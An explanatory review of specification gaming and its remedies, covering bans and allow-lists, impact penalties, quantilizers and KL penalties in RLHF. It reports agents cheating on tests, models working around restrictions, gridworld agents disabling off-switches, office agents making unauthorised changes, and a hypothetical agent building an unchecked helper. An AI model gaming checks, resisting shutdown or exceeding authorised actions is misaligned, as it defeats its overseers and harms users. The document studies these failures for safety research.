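Yudkowsky argued that bans on particular tricks will keep failing as AI systems become more capable. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As its abilities grow, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a large penalty for that. The AI then considers cocaine, and after they ban the known drugs, it plans to invent a new one. Later it considers paying people to hand out the drugs, and then advertising them. After each ban it goes back to harmless work until it becomes capable enough to find new options.

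The quiet periods after a ban are the most worrying. Good behaviour then shows only that none of the AI's current options scores higher on its objective than the harmless ones, so the objective may still be flawed.

Similar options tend to have similar scores, which is why the behaviour that replaces a banned one is often close to it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that an AI probably attempted the banned behaviour because it scored highly. A further reason, suggested by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is that an evaluator compresses many different behaviours into one score, so a valid proof and a convincing fake may receive the same score. If so, banning one kind of fake doesn't lower the scores of the others.

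Banning only some unintended routes can achieve very little, as in this invented example. Honest work scores 60 on the proxy and is worth 60 to the designer. Four unintended routes score 100, 95, 90 and 85 but are worth nothing to the designer. The agent always takes the highest-scoring route available.

| Routes the designer has blocked | Agent's choice | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
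| None | Route A | 100 | 0 |
| A | Route B | 95 | 0 |
| A and B | Route C | 90 | 0 |
| A, B and C | Route D | 85 | 0 |
| All four | Honest work | 60 | 60 |

Blocking three of the four routes gains nothing. A designer who watched only the proxy score would see it fall after each block, and fall most after the one that solved the problem. A fifth route that scored 50 would not need blocking, since honest work already scores higher.

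A designer is less likely to find every profitable route when there are more of them. If the designer has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is 66 percent with four routes and 12 percent with twenty.

Arbital argues that hard limits move gaming elsewhere only if three conditions hold. First, the AI must be searching for any way to bring about some result, so that when one way is blocked it can find another. Second, the domain must be too complicated for the designer to check every alternative. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square is safe because anyone can confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the designer must be unable to state exactly what is valuable. Chess is far too complicated to check, but checkmate has an exact definition, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of bans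 on bad moves.

Arbital's conditions explain why a shield can work for a water tank. The shield bans an outcome, and the algorithm checks every path to it that is possible in the model, so no neighbouring path remains. For a coding agent with a command line, all of the conditions can hold to a considerable degree.

In a comment on the page, one reader agreed that it looks hopeless to maximise a goal while ruling out bad solutions one at a time. The reader therefore expected that sensible developers would not build such systems, and doubted that advanced AI would pursue explicitly written goals. The person who replied thought they disagreed about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a wide range of options, and predicted that they will.

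Evidence from current agents falls between these positions. When Zhong and colleagues made tests read-only, GPT-5 and o3 could still cheat by other means, as the argument predicts. But each of Thaman's four defences, used alone, reduced exploits by 20 to 42 percent. If the agents had always moved to the next-best exploit, most of those reductions would have been close to zero. Many agents apparently did honest work once the obvious shortcut was gone, perhaps because they didn't look for another or gave some weight to what the user wanted. Outside benchmarks, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported cases in which the company's models often worked around restrictions instead of stopping. All of these cases had minimal real-world impact.

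### Allow-lists, least privilege and costlier shortcuts

A designer can list what the agent may do instead of what it may not do. Arbital recommends this approach, in which an AI works only within cautiously drawn categories of approved strategies. In the example above, an allow-list containing only honest work gives a true value of 60 immediately, and the designer never has to discover routes A to D. But the list also excludes good methods nobody thought of. If the agent could have found an honest method worth 80, the true value would be 20 lower than it could have been.

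An allow-list can also be too broad even if it has few entries. The single entry "may run Python programs" allows an immense number of behaviours. Approved actions can also combine to produce an unapproved result, as in the circuit that became a radio.

Least privilege, a long-standing principle in computer security, gives each program only the permissions its job requires. Suppose routes A, B and C depend on internet access or on permission to change the grading files, and honest work needs neither. Removing those permissions closes all three routes even if nobody knew they existed, which is an advantage over a ban-list. But if route D uses only the data the agent needs for honest work, like the shortcut with shared users in *BAITBENCH*, least privilege can't close it, and the agent still chooses D, with a score of 85.

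The remaining option is to make every shortcut score lower on average than honest work, even if all of them stay possible. The designer could inspect some of the finished work and give a score of zero to any that is found to be dishonest. If inspections catch a share p of dishonest work, a route that scores s when undetected averages (1 − p) × s. Route A then falls below the honest score of 60 once p exceeds 40 percent, and the other routes fall below it sooner. At p = 50 percent, the four routes would average 50, 47.5, 45 and 42.5, so an agent that maximises its average score would do the honest work.

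The approaches reinforce one another. If least privilege closes routes A, B and C, inspections need to catch only about 30 percent of dishonest work to make route D score worse on average than honest work. Making honest work easier or rewarding it more also helps. If honest work scored 90, it would beat route D even without inspections. Consistent with this, agents in several benchmarks gamed more when designers made the honest route harder and left the shortcut unchanged.

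Inspections have to catch every profitable route often enough, though, and a high average catch rate doesn't guarantee that. If they catch routes A, B and C 80 percent of the time but route D only 10 percent of the time, D is still worth 76.5 and the agent will take it. An inspector who compares the work with its purpose is more likely to catch D than one who checks for known tricks. But if the agent trains on the inspector's verdicts, those verdicts become part of the proxy, and training will favour whatever dishonest work the inspector tends to miss.

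## Can penalties on side effects limit an agent without listing forbidden actions?

Penalties on side effects can prevent damage that nobody listed in advance, and in some simulated worlds they do so while barely reducing the agent's performance on its task. But the results depend heavily on how the designer measures change, and the penalties do little to prevent gaming that hardly changes the environment.

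Researchers call such a penalty an impact measure. It leaves every action available and charges the agent for large changes to its surroundings, or to what it could achieve there later. If d is the size of the change and λ is the price, the agent maximises

task reward − λ × d

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why penalizing side effects can work better than forbidding them. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette, however much the robot's owner wanted it. A penalty of the right size would outweigh the few seconds saved by breaking the vase, but not the value of the omelette.

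Change is not always bad, but side-effect penalties assume that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding every unmentioned attribute constant is a strict version of the same idea.

Suppose d is the average change in the agent's ability to achieve various other goals. A shortcut gives a reward of 1.0 with d = 0.6, a detour gives 0.9 with d = 0.1, and doing nothing gives 0 with d = 0.

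| λ | Shortcut | Detour | Doing nothing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | Detour |
| 5 | −2.00 | 0.40 | 0 | Detour |
| 10 | −5.00 | −0.10 | 0 | Doing nothing |

The agent takes the shortcut when λ is below 0.2, takes the detour when λ is between 0.2 and 9, and does nothing above 9. The safe range is wide here, but it can be much narrower. If the detour earned 0.6 and caused a change of 0.35, the agent would take it only when λ was between 1.6 and about 1.7. A designer who started at 10 and lowered λ by 1 at a time would see the agent do nothing at 2 and take the shortcut at 1. Lindner and colleagues warn that this common way of tuning λ can skip the safe range.

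### Change compared with what?

An impact measure compares the result of the agent's actions with a baseline state of the world. If the baseline is the starting state, the measure also counts changes that the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer while the agent walks to a goal square. When the customer eats the sushi, some states become unreachable. Agents penalized for lost options relative to the starting state therefore took the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

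The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. However, this baseline causes a different problem, called offsetting. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent keeps receiving a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. Some agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

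The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing by reversing it. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent drops it from a tall building, the method also has to simulate what happens next with and without the action.

### Relative reachability

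The designer must also choose how to measure the deviation from the baseline. A simple measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but this penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. It also fails in a puzzle where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down wedges it in a corner permanently. Pushing it right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable, but the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Both moves therefore receive the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the quicker one and wedges the box.

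Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability counts how many options an action removes. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a world without chance, it is γ^N if the shortest route takes N steps, and 0 if there is no route. With s as the current state and s′ as the baseline,

d(s; s′) = the average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ is 1, so distance doesn't matter. If wedging the box makes six states unreachable, the penalty is 0.6. If pushing the box right makes one unreachable, the penalty is 0.1. With these penalties, the choice between the two moves is the same as the choice between the shortcut and the detour in the first table.

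In the experiments, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline performed well in the sushi, vase and box worlds, while the simple measure failed in the box world with every baseline. But Krakovna and colleagues chose each penalty's size by checking it against a hidden score for the designer's true preferences. A designer who had such a score would need an impact measure much less. The exact method also compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside very small worlds.

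### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the agent's ability to pursue goals instead of its ability to reach states. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most future reward the agent could collect under the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then

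Penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Dividing the penalty by Scale(s), the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), stops the choice of units from affecting the result. For example, if the agent waits, it could earn 10 on one auxiliary goal and 30 on another. If it breaks a machine, it could earn 4 and 28. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 40, so breaking the machine lowers the agent's reward by 0.2λ.

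The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough in the box puzzle. The researchers suggest that this works because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to increase or decrease together. Breaking a machine makes it harder to achieve almost every goal that involves the machine, probably including the one the designer forgot to specify. If the agent preserves these abilities, the designer can correct the objective later and still get good results.

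AUP also penalizes *increases* in the agent's ability to achieve goals. This matters when someone is about to switch the agent off. Disabling the switch keeps far more goals achievable, which is the reason to avoid shutdown in the power-seeking theorems, and AUP penalizes the agent for that gain.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. "Yes" in the table means the agent behaved as well as possible.

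| Method | Doesn't wedge the box | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't undo a rescue | Doesn't interfere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
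| AUP, charging only for decreases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

AUP's advantage over relative reachability seems to come from its baseline and from penalizing increases. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it had both features.

The successful AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and could simulate several steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the off-switch because it compared each action with only one step of inaction, which missed most of the delayed effect. It also never finished its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the game and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent would have received a penalty of λ and a reward of only 1.

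Penalising increases can also discourage useful improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects, which gives an agent more room to improve things. However, in Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent penalised only for decreases disabled its off-switch.

### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from a practical reason to care about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. Their method pays the agent a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

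bonus(s) = β × D(s) × the sum over i of F(i) × V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and β sets how much future tasks matter. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. V_i(s) is γ^N if task i would take N steps from state s.

By itself, this bonus encourages interference, because an agent can keep future tasks involving the sushi achievable by taking it from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start. They replace γ^N with γ^max(N, N′), where N′ is the number of steps the second agent would need to complete the future task.

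Suppose γ is 0.9 and the idle agent could put flowers in a vase in three steps. A real agent that can do this just as quickly earns 0.9³, or about 0.73, before weighting, and an agent that breaks the vase loses all of it. But the idle agent could never use sushi that the customer has already eaten, so N′ is infinite and being able to use the sushi is worth 0 whatever the real agent does. The real agent therefore has no reason to take it.

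The table shows average interference in the sushi world and average side effects in the other worlds. In the last two worlds, the agent collects coins among boxes and can push the boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
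| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start fails whenever the task requires an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin, because the agent then loses that reward and has no reason to avoid further damage. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. The neural network could handle that puzzle but prevented only about two thirds of the side effects.

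### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules decide which cells on a grid live or die at each step. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. Disturbing the nearby green patterns, many of which are fragile, doesn't affect its points. The side-effect score compares the final green cells with those that would have existed without the agent.

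Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On building tasks without random changes, a penalty weight (λ) of 1 reduced damage to green cells from 35 to 21 percent of the maximum but also lowered task performance from 48 to 42 percent. On tasks that involved removing red cells from levels with "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random, a λ of 0.5 reduced green damage only from 28 to 23 percent and raised disturbance of the yellow patterns from 9 to 91 percent. The agents were destroying new growth to keep the board as it had started, much as the agents in the sushi world had interfered with the customer's meal.

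In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then applied AUP to SafeLife with only one auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. They did not design this number to represent green cells. The table compares AUP with the same training method without a penalty.

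| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Building, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with spawners | 11% higher | 39% |

These results are much better evidence than the gridworld results, because SafeLife has billions of states and many ways to cause damage. They also show that avoiding damage doesn't have to reduce an agent's reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped the agents learn the main task, but they did not establish why. The agents were tested in the same environments they were trained in, so these figures don't show how well their caution carries over to new levels.

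The choice of auxiliary goal also mattered. Using a random combination of pixels as the goal cut side effects by 48 percent on the building task with spawners but helped little on the others. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. When they raised λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

### Impact penalties for language-model agents

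Language-model agents often cause side effects while doing ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. This also happened in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, and scoring only task success would miss these errors.

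Nobody can calculate exactly what a language-model agent could achieve under every auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) therefore replaces AUP's auxiliary values with scores from several overseers. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. The system adjusts λ, like a Lagrange multiplier, to meet a violation rate that the designer chooses.

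Overman and Bayati tested this on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure in which players can gain by behaving unethically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

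A moderate penalty cut violations by about two fifths without reducing the reward, but meeting the strict target reduced it substantially. The method also loses much of AUP's appeal because the designer still has to say what kinds of outcome are bad, even without listing forbidden actions. Each overseer looked for problems in a particular area, such as harm or dishonesty, and the system had to detect violations to adjust λ.

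*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on agents that do favours for one team at the possible expense of an absent team. In scenarios designed as traps, the share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 percent, down from 77.5, so part of the added safety came from helping less. This penalty targeted harm to the absent team directly, so the result is only weak evidence about general measures of change.

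Other recent work uses reversibility to decide which tool calls to allow. *POLAR* (2026) gives a call a high score if another call can undo it exactly, a lower one if the agent can only compensate for it, and zero if it uses something up permanently or has an effect outside the system. As *Can You Undo It?* (2026) explains, POLAR then rejects calls that score below a threshold. This turns an impact measure back into a hard limit. *Ajar* (2026) uses similar ideas to evaluate security defences, giving more weight to unnecessary permissions if their effects reach further or are hard to undo.

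### Repairs that create new problems

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting, but some offsetting is useful. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With this baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

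Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, and changing the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. An agent that rescues a vase would keep receiving reward as long as the vase stayed intact. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to resist being switched off, because it still receives reward after finishing the task. Many tasks also have no clear finishing point.

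Keeping the agent from interfering is harder when events are uncertain. Suppose a visitor has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor, but it also shouldn't break the vase in the other 90 percent of cases. The baseline must therefore include whatever the visitor would have done this time. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do this in the real world.

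Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car has no impact compared with a crash, so the stepwise method doesn't penalize it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to define a safe default like this for each kind of task.

Another problem is that these measures track only what the agent itself can achieve. Suppose an agent builds a helper that pursues the main goal, ignores the agent's orders and leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged. The helper could transform its surroundings while the agent's attainable values stayed almost the same. If building the helper lowered the agent's reward by 0.1 and the helper's work then raised it by 5, the agent would gain 4.9 overall. The agents in the gridworlds couldn't build anything, so those tests could not reveal this problem.

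One fix is to count the abilities of anything the agent builds as the agent's own, but this requires a reliable way to recognise a helper, which could be a program running on someone else's computer. Another is to measure what *people* can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, and bases its safeguard on harm to whoever the AI is looking after. This would catch a helper that hurt people, but it requires a good definition of harm.

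### Less latitude or another proxy?

An impact penalty lowers the score for some actions but removes none, so strictly speaking it leaves the agent's effective latitude unchanged. For an agent that reliably maximises its score, the penalty can have the same effect as a limit. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can act as the multiplier for an implied constraint. But a fixed λ, like a fixed fine for collisions, stops working if the reward is high enough. In the first example, with λ at 5, the agent would choose the shortcut again if a flaw in the proxy made the shortcut earn 10 instead of 1, while a hard limit of 0.5 on the change would still rule it out.

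The measure of impact is a second proxy that an agent can game, as is the measure used to enforce a hard limit. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two processes make the same amount of product, but one releases ten tonnes of oxygen and the other two tonnes of poison. The system will choose the poison at any positive penalty weight λ, unless λ is so high that the system shuts the plant down. The designer could fix this by giving more weight to toxic waste, or by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what people value. Either change improves the measure but requires the designer to specify those values, a task that impact measures were supposed to make easier.

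Impact measures are most useful against careless damage, when an agent breaks something because its objective gives it no reason not to. They are much less useful when the exploit changes very little. A cleaning robot that lays a rug over dirt may alter the room less than one that carries the dirt to a bin, so a penalty could even favour the rug. Many of the office errors are similar. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, more than half of the runs with unauthorised changes came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two. Forwarding the wrong email changes about as much as forwarding the right one. A penalty large enough to make the agent ask first would probably also make it hesitate over clear requests.

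## Does optimising less hard work better than restricting actions?

Optimising less hard works better than restricting actions when nobody can list the dangerous actions, because its best guarantee depends on how rare harm is in trusted behaviour, not on how many actions are available. Restricting actions works better against a known danger because it can rule that danger out completely, while optimising less hard only limits how often it happens. Optimising less hard also needs trustworthy behaviour to start from, and it gives up some useful results along with the harmful ones.

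A weak search over many options can be safer than a thorough search over a few. Suppose every plan that exploits a flaw in the proxy scores higher than any legitimate plan. One agent has a million plans, 100 of which are exploits. If it draws ten at random and follows the highest-scoring one, its chance of choosing an exploit is about 0.1 percent. A second agent has only 20 plans, but its designer has overlooked one exploit among them. If it checks all 20, it will certainly choose the exploit. The first agent is safe only while its search stays weak, since with 10,000 draws it would choose an exploit about 63 percent of the time.

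### Satisficing and quantilizers

The simplest form of mild optimisation is satisficing, or accepting any option that passes a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Arbital's broom with the 95 percent threshold is a satisficer, but it could still flood the workshop. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, points out that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold.

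Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer to avoid this. The designer chooses a base distribution D, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The agent ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its probability under D. With q at 100 percent, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a maximiser that considers only actions people might take. If people would almost never build a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely build one either.

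Keeping only the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each action that remains by at most 1/q. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let C(a) be the hidden cost of the action, meaning any harm the proxy leaves out. If C(a) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and add up over all actions:

expected cost under Q = the sum of Q(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/q) × the sum of D(a) × C(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D

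The number of actions doesn't appear in this bound, so a quantilizer with ten billion actions has the same guarantee as one with ten, as long as the average cost under the base distribution is the same. The designer also doesn't need to know which actions are costly.

However, the strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. Suppose a person's choices lead to disaster once in 10,000 decisions. With q at 1 percent, the quantilizer's disaster rate is at most 1 in 100. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

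| Fraction q | Highest possible disaster rate | Chance of a disaster in 100 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% |

These are worst cases, in which every disastrous action ranks within the top fraction q. If disasters were spread evenly through the ranking, the rate would stay at 1 in 10,000. But harmful actions tend to rank near the top when specification gaming occurs, so a designer should take the worst case seriously.

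Best-of-N sampling, which draws N actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest proxy score, has a similar guarantee. The agent can take an action only if one of the N draws produces it, so no action becomes more than N times as likely. Developers often use this method to choose among a language model's answers. Wang and colleagues recommend limiting how heavily the proxy influences that choice instead of searching harder.

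### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound can fail when harm takes several steps and the quantilizer chooses each step separately. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, and a person would take each of them independently once in 100 times. The disaster then happens once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent at every step could take all three with certainty if they have the highest proxy scores. Picking from the top 1 percent of whole plans instead keeps the disaster rate to at most 1 in 10,000. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) takes this approach to tasks with many steps by treating a complete policy as a single "action".

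The bound also assumes that hidden effects are only harmful. Suppose one in 100 of a person's plans has a hidden benefit of 100, and another one in 100 has a hidden harm of 100. With exact imitation of the person, the two cancel out on average. A quantilizer with q at 10 percent might keep all the harmful plans and drop all the beneficial ones, making the average hidden harm 10. Carey proved that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If benefits can be unlimited but harms are limited, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than anything in between.

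When hidden benefits are limited and hidden harms are not, quantilizing has the best guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why an agent can't get the same guarantee by adding a penalty for unlikely actions to the proxy score and taking the action with the best total. Such an agent tends to settle on one action. If there were 10,000 equally likely actions, it would make that action 10,000 times as likely as before, while a quantilizer with q at 1 percent could make it at most 100 times as likely. The agent could therefore always choose the one action with an enormous hidden harm.

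Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people doing each one. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being as far to the right as possible. An agent trained on the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill. In another task, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so the fully optimised agent leaned over and fell. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely.

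The quantilizers earned more true reward than the fully optimised agents in all three tasks, but did not reliably beat plain imitation. The hopping robot with q at 1 percent did substantially better than the imitator, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the car and pinball tasks. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. One likely reason for the poor results is that the agents learned from a limited number of recordings and could only approximate the distribution the theory describes.

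### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty than a quantilizer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The developer then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model before this training, and β sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one:

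KL(π, π₀) = the sum over outputs x of π(x) × log(π(x)/π₀(x))

The penalty leaves every output available but makes it costly to produce outputs that the original model rarely would.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provided early evidence for limiting how far a language model moves from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. As the language model moved further, its gold score rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept improving. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), larger proxy models and more data reduced the problem. Because the gold model was a substitute for people, the 2022 experiment did not measure any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

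KL divergence has a serious weakness as a safety measure. Because it is an average over outputs, it can stay small even when a policy makes one rare output vastly more common. If training raises an output's probability from one in a billion to one in 100, the output becomes ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. A quantilizer with the same divergence could make no output more than about 1.2 times as likely.

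*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and shows that this weakness matters when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, but a true value no better than the original model's.

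Suppose the average error starts near zero, and the agent occasionally produces outputs with enormous errors, raising its average proxy reward by about 10. It could produce errors above 1,000 one time in 100, or errors above a million one time in 100,000. The original model produces an error above t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case below, and e^−t in the light-tailed case.

| Errors the agent exploits | How often | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
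|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, the agent can achieve the same gain with a penalty about 500 times smaller by exploiting rarer and larger errors. It can keep moving to more extreme errors until the penalty is negligible. Exploiting more extreme errors doesn't reduce the penalty in this way when the tail is light. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true value, relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit.

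"Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation achieves nothing. It does not imply a disaster, because in the model the rest of the agent's behaviour stays about the same. Training might not find these policies, since many others also score highly. Kwa and colleagues found a similar result for an agent that accepts any output above a very high threshold, so satisficing does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors.

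They tested two openly available reward models and found mostly light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for outputs that one of the models overrated also found little to exploit. Producing the best of these outputs 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring, but the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible text, and future reward models might behave differently.

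Light tails don't guarantee safety if errors are related to true value. For example, a reward model might be accurate about very good answers but very inconsistent about mediocre ones. The answers with the highest proxy scores would then mostly be mediocre ones that the model overrated. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence like this explains why Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

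Limiting the size of the reward would prevent the infinite gains, but it can introduce another error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a share-trading agent whose reward is capped at both ends has no reason to distinguish a bad day from the collapse of the fund.

### A penalty that grows faster

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the usual penalty, based on their guarantee for policies that stay close to a base policy. One replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which increases much faster when a policy does something that was very rare under the base policy. In the heavy-tailed example, this makes the penalty larger when the policy exploits rarer errors. The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for producing errors above 1,000 one time in 100, and about 100 million for producing errors above a million one time in 100,000.

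They also compare how often the agent reaches each situation, instead of comparing only its choices within a situation. Small changes in action can add up over time. In their insulin simulation, for instance, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. (Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true objective and the cost of insulin as the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version.)

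The table shows the true reward in four tasks. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
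| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

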